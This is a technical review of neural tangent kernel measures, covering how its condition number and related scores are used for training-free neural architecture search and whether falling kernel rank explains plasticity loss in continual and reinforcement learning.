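Computing the NTK's condition number κ takes only a batch of inputs and a set of random weights. Some researchers therefore use it to compare architectures, the layouts of operations and connections that define a network, without training any of them. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the search for a good architecture among thousands of candidates or more. Training each candidate fully is the most reliable way to compare them, but it takes a lot of computation. The search that produced the NASNet architecture in 2018 took 2,000 GPU-days.

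*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2021) proposed TE-NAS, which needs much less compute. It scores trainability by κ and expressivity by the number of linear regions, then combines the two rankings.

### How TE-NAS works

TE-NAS scores trainability by computing κ from the empirical NTK on 32 training images, for three random draws of the initial weights. A low κ is better because the slowest component of the residual shrinks faster.

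The NTK's condition number on 32 images can be far from its value on the whole training set. For a very deep, fully connected ReLU network at the edge of chaos, the condition number on n images approaches (n + 3)/3, which is about 12 for 32 images and about 16,700 for 50,000. But TE-NAS only needs to rank the candidates roughly correctly. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) argues that a noisy or biased estimate is acceptable here because such scores are mainly used to discard poor architectures rather than to find the best one.

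The expressivity score is based on the regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space. Within a region, the same units are active for every input, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The earlier example with two hidden units and three straight pieces has three regions. TE-NAS passes 5,000 images through the network and counts the distinct patterns of active and inactive units. The count cannot exceed 5,000, and it misses any region that contains none of the images.

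This count describes the network's function at its random initial weights, whereas expressivity concerns all the functions the network can represent. A follow-up paper, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2021), cites experiments in which the number of regions stayed roughly constant during training. This gives some support for counting regions before training.

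The candidate networks consist of stacked copies of a small module called a cell. In the benchmark NAS-Bench-201, a cell has six connections, each with one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that copies its input, or no operation at all. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures, and the benchmark lists the accuracy of every one after training. TE-NAS searches them as follows:

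1. Start with a "supernet" that has all five operations on every connection.
2. Remove one operation temporarily and measure the changes in κ and the number of regions. Repeat this for every remaining operation.
3. Rank the operations by how much their removal lowers κ, and separately by how little it lowers the number of regions. Add the two ranks.
4. On each connection, permanently remove the operation whose removal does most for κ at the least cost in regions, according to the summed ranks. Return to step 2 until each connection has one operation left.

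On NAS-Bench-201, TE-NAS's pruning search takes four rounds and 84 trial removals. TE-NAS ranks the removals by the change in the NTK's condition number κ and by the change in the number of linear regions, then adds the two rankings, because the two quantities have very different magnitudes. On CIFAR-100, adding the rankings found a network with 71.24% test accuracy, compared with 70.47% for adding the raw changes.

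### What the search found

Chen and colleagues used the Kendall correlation to measure how well each score predicts test accuracy. This is the share of architecture pairs ranked in the same order by score and by accuracy, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. On NAS-Bench-201, the correlation was −0.42 for κ and 0.5 for the number of regions. Ignoring ties, the network with the lower κ was therefore more accurate in 71% of pairs, and the network with more regions was more accurate in 75%.

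The architectures that TE-NAS selected had the following average test accuracies. ImageNet-16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images and 120 classes.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by TE-NAS | 93.90% | 71.24% | 42.38% |
| ResNet, designed by hand | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best in the benchmark | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

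The TE-NAS search took 26 minutes on one GPU. TE-NAS beat the other training-free method in the comparison on all three datasets, but it beat the hand-designed ResNet only on CIFAR-100.

Chen and colleagues also searched the much larger DARTS space, which has eight operations. TE-NAS found a network with a 2.63% error on CIFAR-10 in 0.05 GPU-days. On the full ImageNet dataset, it found a network with a top-1 error of 24.5% and a top-5 error of 7.5% in four hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti. (Top-5 error counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.) PC-DARTS, a leading method of the time, reached a top-1 error of 24.2% but took 3.8 GPU-days to search. These search times exclude the full training of the selected network.

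### Why one kernel number was not enough

TE-NAS measures trainability by the condition number κ of the NTK and expressivity by the number of linear regions. On CIFAR-100, pruning by κ alone gave 69.25% accuracy, pruning by regions alone gave 70.48%, and using both gave 71.24%. The improvement from adding the region count to κ suggests that κ does not capture both properties.

The two scores also favour different architectures. The 10% of networks with the lowest κ have many skip connections, while the 10% with the most regions have many 1 × 1 convolutions. The supernet has many regions but a very high κ, so it is expressive but hard to train. Pruning mainly lowers κ in the early rounds, and later rounds refine the architecture without losing many regions.

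The exact rank of the NTK would probably be no better as a single score. Networks in NAS-Bench-201 typically have hundreds of thousands of weights, so most of their kernels on 32 images are likely to have full rank, and most candidates would tie.

Both scores describe how well a network can fit its training data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and neither measures generalisation. They explain the correlation with test accuracy by noting that networks in NAS-Bench-201 with high training accuracy also tend to have high test accuracy. In a search space without this pattern, κ could be misleading, as it is for the deep chaotic networks described earlier, which have κ close to 1 but fail to generalise to new images.

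### Adding a score for generalisation

The follow-up adds a third score, which uses the kernel to predict the labels of new examples from those of the training examples:

ŷ_new = K(new, train) K(train, train)⁻¹ y_train

Here K(new, train) contains the kernel entries between new and training examples. If the network's outputs start at zero, these are the predictions it would make after fitting its training data in the linearised regime. The score is the error of these predictions, so computing it requires labels, unlike computing κ or the region count. To save computation, Chen and colleagues used only the part of the kernel from the last layer's weights.

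On NAS-Bench-201, this error correlated more strongly with test accuracy than with training accuracy, while the region count correlated more strongly with training accuracy. This supports treating the two as measures of different properties. The follow-up reports a correlation of −0.59 for κ, stronger than the original −0.42.

In a reinforcement learning search on CIFAR-100, the region count alone led to 69.06% accuracy, κ alone to 69.27%, the prediction error alone to 69.68%, and all three together to 70.42%. Single-score results varied by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points between runs, so their order is uncertain. In the original pruning experiment, κ had done worse than the region count, but here the two were about equal.

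Chen and colleagues also added the three scores to four search methods in the DARTS space and tested the resulting networks on ImageNet:

| Search method | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, three scores | Weights, original | Weights, three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE-NAS | 26.2% | 23.6% | 6.3 million | 6.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 25.1% | 3.8 million | 5.6 million |
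| Evolution | 29.1% | 26.3% | 3.3 million | 4.8 million |
| FP-NAS | 31.2% | 23.7% | 3.4 million | 6.1 million |

The original TE-NAS result here is worse than the 24.5% error from searching on ImageNet directly because it comes from a search on CIFAR-10. Using the scores lowered the error for every method, but it also led to larger networks every time, so some of the improvement may come from size alone.

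### Tests in other search spaces

*Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2022) cites a proof by Yang and Littwin that extends the main NTK results to any reasonable architecture, including recurrent and graph networks. This proof gave a theoretical reason to expect κ to work for many kinds of architecture. But the results concern very wide networks, and most of the evidence that NTK scores predict accuracy came from NAS-Bench-201.

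Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, tested three NTK scores in a wider range of search spaces. They sampled 1,000 architectures from each space, computed the scores at initialisation and compared them with test accuracy after full training. The scores were −κ, the average entry of K, and the Frobenius norm of K, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

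The argument for the Frobenius norm is that training is fast when the smallest eigenvalue is large, and the norm is an upper bound on that eigenvalue. The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 9, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the norm is 9.06, about 900 times the smallest eigenvalue.

Mok and colleagues reproduced the published correlations for κ and the average entry on NAS-Bench-201, but the scores did much worse elsewhere. The last column of the table shows label-gradient alignment (LGA), a score they proposed, measured after one epoch of training.

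| Search space | Frobenius norm | Average entry | κ, sign reversed | LGA after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.022 | −0.023 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| DARTS | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.408 |
| ENAS | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.416 |
| NASNet | −0.073 | −0.075 | 0.146 | 0.357 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.013 | 0.396 |

A correlation of 0.094 means that κ orders about 55% of pairs correctly, and 0.013 means about 51%, barely better than chance.

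Even on NAS-Bench-201, the scores were unreliable among networks of similar quality. Mok and colleagues divided the architectures into ten groups by accuracy and repeatedly sampled 100 from each group. Within most groups, the correlation between score and accuracy varied greatly between samples. A score may therefore separate good architectures from bad ones but fail to identify the best of the good ones, as the last stage of a search requires.

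The results also depended on the batch normalisation setting and the initial weights. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using an average and spread taken from either the current batch or stored values. On NAS-Bench-201, κ generally worked better with stored values, and the other two scores with the current batch. The correlations for the Frobenius norm and the average entry fell close to zero when the initial weights were drawn from a plain Gaussian distribution, while κ was more robust.

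Results were even weaker for vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer* (2024) trained 100 randomly sampled architectures to convergence and tested four NTK scores, including one based on κ. The Kendall correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.07.

### Measuring the kernel after brief training

Mok and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in the kernel, which moved quickly away from its initial value during the first epochs. They therefore train each candidate briefly before computing LGA. LGA is the correlation between the entries of K and those of a matrix that has 1 for each pair of images in the same class and −1 for every other pair. It is high when a training step on one image mostly affects the outputs for other images of the same class.

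After one epoch, LGA had a higher correlation with final accuracy than the initial NTK scores in all five spaces in the table. Training alone does not explain LGA's advantage, because when Mok and colleagues measured all the scores after one, three, five and ten epochs on NAS-Bench-201, only LGA improved steadily on all three datasets.

The search then sampled 100 architectures at random, trained each for five epochs and chose the one with the highest LGA. The chosen architectures averaged 94.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 71.56% on CIFAR-100 and 46.30% on ImageNet-16-120. The improvement over TE-NAS was small on the CIFAR datasets but almost four percentage points on ImageNet-16-120. The paper reports that the search took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as TE-NAS.

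### Comparison with the number of weights

Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so a useful score should do better than counting weights. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, repeatedly drew 100 random networks from NAS-Bench-201 and chose one by each score. Choosing the network with the most weights gave an average accuracy of 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Choosing by κ gave 91.9% and 66.6%, and choosing by TE-NAS's region count gave 92.3% and 66.2%. On ImageNet-16-120, the region count did best of the three, with 43.1%.

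Some researchers argue that training-free scores work mainly because they correlate with network size. The correlation between κ and size was only 0.30 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.36 on NAS-Bench-101, which is too weak to settle the matter. A better test compared networks with the same number of weights, in eight groups of 135 to 1,602 networks. The training-free scores lost much of their value in this test, and one of them, a measure of linear regions rather than κ, did worse than random choice.

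A more recent comparison, *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers four search spaces. It reports the Spearman correlation, which compares the architectures' ranks by score with their ranks by accuracy:

| Search space | What varies | TE-NAS | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Operations | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | Operations and connections | 0.296 | 0.397 |
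| TransNAS-Bench-101 | Structure and task | 0.295 | 0.510 |
| NATS-Bench, size version | Width | 0.205 | 0.824 |

Counting weights gave the better ranking in every space, although the difference on NAS-Bench-201 was small. The large gap in the last row may arise because κ differs little between wide networks with the same structure. As a network gets wider, its kernel approaches a limit that does not depend on the width.

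A better overall ranking does not always lead to a better final choice. When selecting one network from 3,000, TE-NAS reached 44.55% accuracy on ImageNet-16-120, compared with 42.80% for the number of weights, but it did worse on both CIFAR datasets. In the DARTS space, TE-NAS's published error of 2.63% on CIFAR-10 still compares well with the 3.09% average that Yang and colleagues obtained in a separate experiment by training a randomly chosen cell.

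Some training-free methods beat the number of weights. *CoRA-NAS* combines five measures, including the number of weights but not κ, and reaches a correlation of 0.927 on NAS-Bench-201. On the size version of NATS-Bench, it reaches only 0.747, below the 0.824 for the number of weights alone. Training about 6% of the architectures for about 15% of the usual schedule raised its correlation there to 0.894.

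Size is also a strong baseline for language models. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) tested 500 variants of BERT, a transformer that produces representations of text. The number of weights had a Kendall correlation of 0.44 with performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The correlations for all the training-free scores in the test were well below that.

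*Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) also scored 500 architectures of this type, but controlled for the number of weights and the amount of computation. With these controls, its own score, calculated from the architecture's specification alone, had a correlation of 0.477, and the best competing training-free score had 0.444. Training-free scores can therefore contain information beyond size, but neither of these two is the NTK's condition number.

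## Falling rank as an explanation of lost plasticity

A network that learns a sequence of tasks, starting each one with the weights it learned on the last, often learns later tasks worse than a newly initialised network would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is separate from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at earlier tasks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it cannot reduce its loss as effectively as a randomly initialised network can. On this definition, plasticity is how well the network's current weights serve as a starting point for training, and a network may lose it and later regain it.

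The NTK is an obvious place to look for the cause of lost plasticity, because K at the start of a task determines which errors the next gradient steps can remove. The two-weight network f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), with a = 1 and b = 2, gives an extreme example. On the input 1, its output is 2 and its kernel is the single number 5. If the first task has the target −20, the residual is 22, and one gradient step with η = 0.1 changes a to −3.4 and b to −0.2. The unit is now inactive on this input, so the output and both derivatives are zero, and the kernel's rank has fallen from 1 to 0. If the next task has the target 5 for the same input, gradient descent cannot change the weights. A fresh network with the original weights reaches 5.00 in three steps at the same learning rate.

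Large networks rarely fail this completely. Most research is on the gradual loss of plasticity over tens or hundreds of tasks, and whether a partial collapse in the kernel's rank explains it.

### Similar kernels from different causes

Lyle and colleagues produced plasticity loss in several ways. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict random targets for MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target, and then trained them on a new set of random targets. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second, even if nothing was added to the second task's targets. Targets with large offsets also arise in reinforcement learning. If the reward is at most 1 per step and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the values the network has to predict can be close to 100.

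In another experiment, convolutional networks memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 images while a fraction of the labels changed at regular intervals. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, but performance declined much faster at 10%. In a small network trained on random MNIST labels, the first updates after a complete change of labels tended to raise a unit's input for every image or lower it for every image. Many ReLU units then became inactive on all the images. Others became active on all of them and behaved like linear functions, which let gradients through but added nothing to the network's expressivity.

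Lyle and colleagues computed the empirical NTK on batches of 64 examples for a freshly initialised network and three networks that had lost plasticity. In all three, the off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix. The network trained on shifted targets had a kernel close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-1 matrix after only a few hundred steps. In a ReLU network trained on changing random labels, inactive units gave the kernel a block structure. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, produced a similar but milder pattern.

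These kernels suggest that different causes of plasticity loss lead to a common end state. But K can have full rank even if its off-diagonal entries match those of a low-rank matrix, because the diagonal also affects the rank. For example, if the kernel on 64 examples is the identity matrix plus a matrix with 9 in every position, one eigenvalue is 577 and the other 63 are 1. The exact rank is still 64, but the kernel is badly conditioned. The learning rate must stay below 2/577, and at η = 1/577, shrinking a slow component of the error to 0.1% of its initial size takes about 4,000 steps. With the identity matrix alone, one step at η = 1 would remove every component.

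Lyle and colleagues treat poor conditioning as the warning sign and recommend the kernel as a diagnostic tool. They compared the four kernels visually, as heat maps. This is weaker evidence than a measured relationship between rank and performance.

The kernel's spectrum matters more when targets change. A small gradient step reduces the squared loss in proportion to rᵀKr, where r is the residual and K is the kernel. A kernel with only a few large eigenvalues is enough for a task whose residual lies along their eigenvectors. When the targets change, the new residual may lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and the loss then falls slowly.

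### Correlated gradients and churn

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way falling rank could damage later learning. An agent usually updates its network on a small batch of its experience. Each update also changes the network's outputs for inputs outside the batch, and these changes are called churn.

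Let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example in the batch and a 0 for every other example. For squared loss, the residual equation becomes

r_new = (I − ηKS) r

The churn on an example i outside the batch is therefore −η times the sum of K_ij r_j over the examples j in the batch.

For example, suppose a kernel on two examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the residual is (1, −1). A step with η = 0.5 on the first example alone halves that example's residual but moves the other's from −1 to −1.45. The kernel's eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the residual lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1. The correlation between the two gradients produces both the churn and the small eigenvalue.

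Tang and colleagues report that plasticity loss comes with a gradual fall in the rank of the NTK and a rise in churn. In their account, gradient descent favours simple functions, and it fits them by making the gradients of different examples more alike, which lowers the rank. When the next task arrives, each update disturbs more of the outputs for other examples. Learning becomes less stable, the rank falls further, and the cycle repeats with each new task.

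The residual equation supports part of this account by showing how K determines churn at a given step. The claim that rank must fall from task to task is based on a verbal argument about simple functions. Rank can also fall without any increase in churn. In the two-weight network with the inactive unit, K is zero, so the network has no churn and cannot learn. Prakash and colleagues similarly argue against the churn explanation on the grounds that learning can fail even when the outputs are stable.

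### Penalising churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, had already proposed reducing churn for agents that learn a single task. They argued that churn in an agent's value estimates and churn in its policy increase each other and bias the updates throughout learning. Tang and colleagues extended the method to sequences of tasks and called it C-CHAIN. At each update, C-CHAIN takes a second batch of reference examples and adds half the average squared churn on those examples to the loss.

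The effect is easiest to see with one training example and one reference example. Let r be the residual of the training example, g its gradient and k the kernel entry for the pair. The churn is −ηkr, so the penalty is ½η²k²r². By the product rule, its gradient with respect to the weights is

η²r²k∇k + η²k²r g

A descent step on the first term brings k closer to zero, which makes the two gradients less correlated. The second term is a multiple of rg, the ordinary gradient for the training example, so it changes only the size of the step. Tang and colleagues identify both effects and argue that together they counter plasticity loss.

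Smaller off-diagonal entries do favour a higher rank. If K has R nonzero eigenvalues, the square of their sum is at most R times the sum of their squares. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of K, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries of K. Therefore

R ≥ (trace of K)² / (sum of all squared entries of K)

Shrinking the off-diagonal entries while keeping the diagonal fixed raises this lower bound. In the example with two inputs, lowering the off-diagonal entry from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the bound from 1.1 to 1.98. But if all the entries shrink by the same factor, churn falls and the bound stays the same. A network could therefore reduce the penalty without raising the bound, by becoming less sensitive to its weights.

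A network whose kernel has no off-diagonal entries, however, generalizes poorly. The deep chaotic networks of Xiao and colleagues had nearly diagonal kernels and could fit any training labels, but their test accuracy was at chance level. An agent needs some correlation between gradients to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. How strong the penalty should be therefore depends on how much the outputs for different inputs should change together.

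Tang and colleagues tested C-CHAIN in 24 continual learning environments from the OpenAI Gym Control, ProcGen, DeepMind Control Suite and MinAtar benchmarks. C-CHAIN improved performance and beat related methods in most of the environments. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) separately compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. C-CHAIN learned each task better than PPO in 15 of 18 settings, but it forgot earlier tasks more than PPO did in more than half of the settings. A method that resets inactive units learned new tasks better than PPO in ten settings, and an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their initial values did so in eight.

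This is good evidence that reducing churn helps agents keep learning, but weaker evidence that rank is the reason, because the penalty also changes the step size.

### How much of the error training can remove in time

Prakash and colleagues attribute plasticity loss to a sharp fall in the epsilon-rank, the number of eigenvalues large enough to be useful within the available training steps. They call this fall "spectral collapse". Their argument starts from a necessary condition for success on a new task.

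Let r_slow be the part of the initial residual r along eigenvectors below the threshold, and r_fast the rest. The earlier inequality γ|r_slow| ≤ √(2v) has to hold for the final loss to be at most v. The two parts are perpendicular, so squaring the inequality gives

|r_fast|² / |r|² ≥ 1 − 2v / (γ²|r|²)

The version printed in the paper has √(2v) in place of 2v.

The fraction 2v/|r|² is the share of the initial squared residual that may remain after training. If the task allows 1% to remain and γ = 0.5, the fast part must make up at least 96% of the initial squared residual. With γ = 0.001, the value in their experiment, the condition excludes nothing unless training must reduce the squared residual by a factor of more than a million.

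The condition also depends on the direction of the residual, while the epsilon-rank only counts fast eigenvectors. If 100 of 1,000 eigenvectors are fast and the residual points in a random direction, the fast part makes up 10% of the residual's squared length on average, far below 96%. But a task whose residual lies along those 100 eigenvectors meets the condition with the same kernel. Prakash and colleagues conclude that success becomes "statistically impossible" as the fast set shrinks, which assumes that the residual is spread over many eigenvectors.

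### Permuted MNIST and the confidence of the classifier

Prakash and colleagues tested the idea on Permuted MNIST. Each task rearranges the pixels of all the images in the same new random way and keeps the labels. They proved that this does not change the infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network in which only the first layer learns. The inner product of two images stays the same when their pixels are rearranged in the same way. Rearranging the pixels also has the same effect on a unit as rearranging its weights. Because those weights are independent normal variables at initialisation, the distribution of active units stays the same too.

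All the tasks are therefore equally difficult for a fresh network, apart from chance differences in finite networks. If a network does worse on the 300th task than on the first, the cause must be its earlier training. This makes Permuted MNIST a good benchmark for plasticity. But the proof covers only random weights, so it does not apply to the kernel of a trained network.

The experiment used a linearised ReLU network of width 1,000, with fixed output weights and a fixed pattern of active units for each input. For cross-entropy loss, the relevant matrix is Q^½KQ^½, where Q contains the derivatives of the softmax probabilities. Across tasks, training accuracy correlated with the epsilon-rank of this weighted matrix, while the epsilon-rank of K stayed fairly flat.

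In this model, training cannot change the Jacobian for a given set of images, because the derivative of an output with respect to a first-layer weight depends only on the input, the fixed output weights and the fixed pattern of active units. K therefore could not change either, but the network still lost plasticity. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which plasticity is lost only if the rank of K falls.

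Training could change only the Q part of the weighted matrix, and the entries of Q shrink as the classifier grows more confident. With two classes, one of which has probability p, each entry has size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that starts a new task with confident but wrong predictions could therefore have a low weighted epsilon-rank even if K has not changed.

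The weighted epsilon-rank may also exaggerate the difficulty of such a task. It comes from a linear approximation around the current probabilities, and when p is near 0 or 1, a small change in the outputs barely changes them. But if the prediction is wrong, the error p − y is then close to its maximum size. Each gradient step changes the outputs by −ηK(p − y), so they move steadily until the probabilities begin to change. The network needs extra steps to undo its confidence, but it can need far fewer than one would predict from the tiny eigenvalues.

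### Keeping the spectrum wide

For ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues used the Hessian of the loss instead of the NTK, measuring its spectrum before the network trained on each task. In Continual ImageNet, where each task is to tell apart a new pair of image classes, the spectrum under ordinary training was broad at task 50. By task 300, only a few isolated eigenvalues remained away from zero.

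They then designed L2-ER, a training method that adds two terms to the loss to prevent this collapse. An L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small. An effective-rank (ER) term rewards hidden-layer activities that spread evenly over many directions, as measured by the entropy effective rank of their singular values.

A standard approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix motivates the ER term. For each layer, the approximation is the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the activities entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so raising the rank of the activities raises the rank of the approximation.

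However, the approximation can greatly overstate the true rank. With one output and 100 examples, each example contributes a matrix of rank 1, so a layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank at most 100, while the Kronecker product can have rank up to 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues give a better reason to expect the ER term to help. They argue that K has full rank if one layer's activities are linearly independent across examples and every example's backward derivatives at that layer are nonzero.

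Prakash and colleagues compared L2-ER with six alternatives on four benchmarks. They used Permuted MNIST, with 800 tasks; Continual ImageNet; Incremental CIFAR, which starts with five classes and adds five at a time up to 100; and Slippery Ant, in which a simulated robot must adapt to changes in friction. They ran each method with ten random seeds on Continual ImageNet and five on the other benchmarks.

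| Method | What it changes directly | Where the network lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | All four benchmarks |
| ER term alone | Spread of activities | All four benchmarks |
| L2 penalty alone | Size of weights | Continual ImageNet |
| Continual backpropagation | Resets selected units | Incremental CIFAR |
| Layer normalisation and L2 | Inputs to units, size of weights | Permuted MNIST |
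| Spectral regularisation | Largest singular value of each layer's weights | Incremental CIFAR |
| L2-ER | Spread of activities, size of weights | None |

The ER term is the most direct attempt in the table to raise a rank, but on its own it did not preserve plasticity on any benchmark. The L2 penalty, which does not target rank, preserved it on three of the four. On the fourth, Continual ImageNet, the L2 penalty worked only with the ER term added, so a higher feature rank can help once something else controls the size of the weights.

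On Permuted MNIST, the methods that lost plasticity ended up with sparse Hessian spectra, while those that kept it had dense ones. With the L2 penalty alone, accuracy fell by only about 1%, but the spectrum still became somewhat narrower. Hessian rank and accuracy were also positively related on Continual ImageNet. On Incremental CIFAR, the relationship was unclear over the full sequence of 20 tasks but clearer over the first ten. Prakash and colleagues explain that the later tasks are harder and consist mostly of classes the network already knows, so a low rank at the start of a task can mean that the network has already learned most of it.

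The Permuted MNIST experiments used a fixed learning rate of 0.01 to make the loss of plasticity more visible, because smaller rates led to only marginal differences in performance. For a fixed kernel, a smaller learning rate raises the threshold and so lowers the epsilon-rank, which would make learning harder. If smaller rates protect plasticity, they probably do so by limiting how much earlier tasks change the network.

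### Gradients that shrink without a loss of rank

The gradient Jᵀr can become small because of the Jacobian J or the residual r, but the rank of K depends only on the Jacobian. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, attribute plasticity loss in reinforcement learning to both causes and give a theorem for the one involving the residual.

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds the data from k episodes, and the network's weights exactly minimise the average loss over the first k − 1. At those weights, the gradient of the old average loss is zero. The newest episode makes up 1/k of the buffer, so the gradient of the new average loss is

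(1/k) × (gradient of the loss on the newest episode)

When training resumes after 1,000 episodes, the gradient from new data is scaled by 1/1,000, so the network responds slowly to that data even if the neural tangent kernel K has full rank.

In most reinforcement learning algorithms, the targets also change during training because they include the network's own estimates of future rewards. This adds a second term to the gradient, and that term need not shrink as 1/k. Wu and colleagues remove the term by considering the last step of an episode, where no future rewards remain. The theorem therefore guarantees the 1/k decay only for that step, and it assumes exact minimisation after every episode.

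The 1/k factor also comes from the composition of the data, not from a defect in the network. The newest episode would have the same small weight in the loss of a fresh network trained on the same buffer. The theorem does not establish whether the fresh network would learn the buffer faster or slower than the old one. By Lyle and colleagues' definition, slow adaptation of this kind is not necessarily a loss of plasticity.

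Wu and colleagues counter the decay by sampling recent data more often. The chance of drawing an example falls linearly with its age, down to a minimum. This raised the interquartile mean of the returns (the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters) by 13.7% to 30.1% across algorithms and environments. In a simulated humanoid running task, the gain was largest when the agent made five updates for each new piece of data. Sampling older data more often instead led to smaller gradients, more inactive units and lower returns.

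Wu and colleagues make a weaker case for rank collapse. They note that an overparameterised network has a full-rank kernel at random initialisation, and that a reinforcement learning agent starts each round from trained weights, which lack this guarantee. But this does not show that the rank falls. They offer no theorem for this step, and their experiments measure plasticity by the share of units that receive very small gradients. The paper therefore adds a second possible cause of plasticity loss but little new evidence for rank collapse.

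### Feature rank and inactive units

Before these studies, researchers often attributed plasticity loss to a fall in the rank of a network's features, the activations of its last hidden layer. In a network with one output, the rank of K is at least the feature rank, because the last layer's contribution to K has the same rank as the features and adding the other layers' contributions cannot lower it. The feature rank can therefore collapse while K keeps full rank. For example, a network with two units in its last hidden layer has a feature rank of at most 2 on any dataset, but its earlier layers may still allow it to fit hundreds of examples.

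The ER term failed when used alone, which is evidence that feature rank does not fully explain lost plasticity. *Reset & Distill* (2024) reviews similar evidence from earlier work, where the correlation between feature rank and plasticity loss depended on how hard the agent's reward function was to learn.

Inactive units are another possible explanation for lost plasticity. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every example contributes nothing to K, but many units in a wide network can become inactive before the rank of K falls. The eigenvalues of K may shrink sooner.

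Networks also lose plasticity without accumulating inactive units. Lyle and colleagues found that leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity even though their units always let some gradient through. On Incremental CIFAR, Prakash and colleagues found that the number of inactive units fell over the sequence of tasks, partly because the growing set of images was more likely to activate each unit at least once. According to *Reset & Distill*, earlier work found that inactive units affected plasticity only in fully connected networks.

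Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO with two methods that train networks without gradients. Evolution strategies test many random perturbations of a network's weights and move the weights towards the successful ones. A genetic algorithm keeps the best networks from a population and mutates them. In runs of 20 tasks, the share of inactive units kept rising under PPO, while under the evolutionary methods it depended on the task but did not rise when tasks changed. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten of the 18 settings, even though its networks' weights sometimes grew by orders of magnitude.

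Nisioti and colleagues conclude that changing tasks does not by itself cause inactive units to accumulate, and that this may happen only with gradient-based training. They do not test whether a low-rank kernel harms gradient descent. The kernel describes small changes in the weights, but a mutation can be large enough to reactivate a unit that receives no gradient.

### Is Hessian rank a better explanation?

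Prakash and colleagues argue that inactive units, low feature rank and large weights are all aspects of a collapse in the Hessian's spectrum. They cite earlier work by Lewandowski and others, who found that plasticity loss correlated with a fall in the rank of part of the Hessian. This explanation has broader evidence than the others, because several methods with different targets preserved both the Hessian's spectrum and the network's plasticity.

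When the fit is not perfect, however, the Hessian's rank can differ from that of K, because the Hessian includes a term that depends on the errors. At the start of a new task the errors are large, so this term may be large too. A fall in Hessian rank could then come from this term, from smaller entries of Q or from a collapse of K.

The L2 penalty makes the comparison even harder. If the penalty is q times the sum of the squared weights, it adds 2q to every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. Prakash and colleagues use this to justify combining the penalty with the ER term. But the extra 2q also applies to weight changes that don't affect any output, so it raises the Hessian's rank without helping the network fit anything. The penalty more likely helps by keeping the weights small, which can prevent extreme outputs and the very small entries of Q that come with them.

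### Which experiments changed rank alone?

To show that falling rank causes plasticity loss, an experiment would have to change the rank of the kernel while keeping everything else the same. None of the methods above does this. C-CHAIN changes the step size, L2-ER changes the size of the weights, and sampling recent data changes what the network learns from. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim is empirical and leave it to future work to explain how the spectrum evolves during training.

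One of their experiments comes closer to showing that low rank causes loss of plasticity. In the linearised network, they started training with low-rank features and found that this made the later loss of plasticity worse. The low rank came first, so the decline cannot have caused it. But a low-rank start also changes the network's initial outputs and its performance on the first task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank on later tasks.

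Plasticity injection, a method by Nikishin and others that Wu and colleagues included in their comparison, replaces the network's final layer with a fresh one without changing the network's outputs. The residual on the next task therefore stays the same, so any immediate difference in learning must come from the weights. But fresh weights also change the size of the gradients, so an improvement would not show that rank was responsible.

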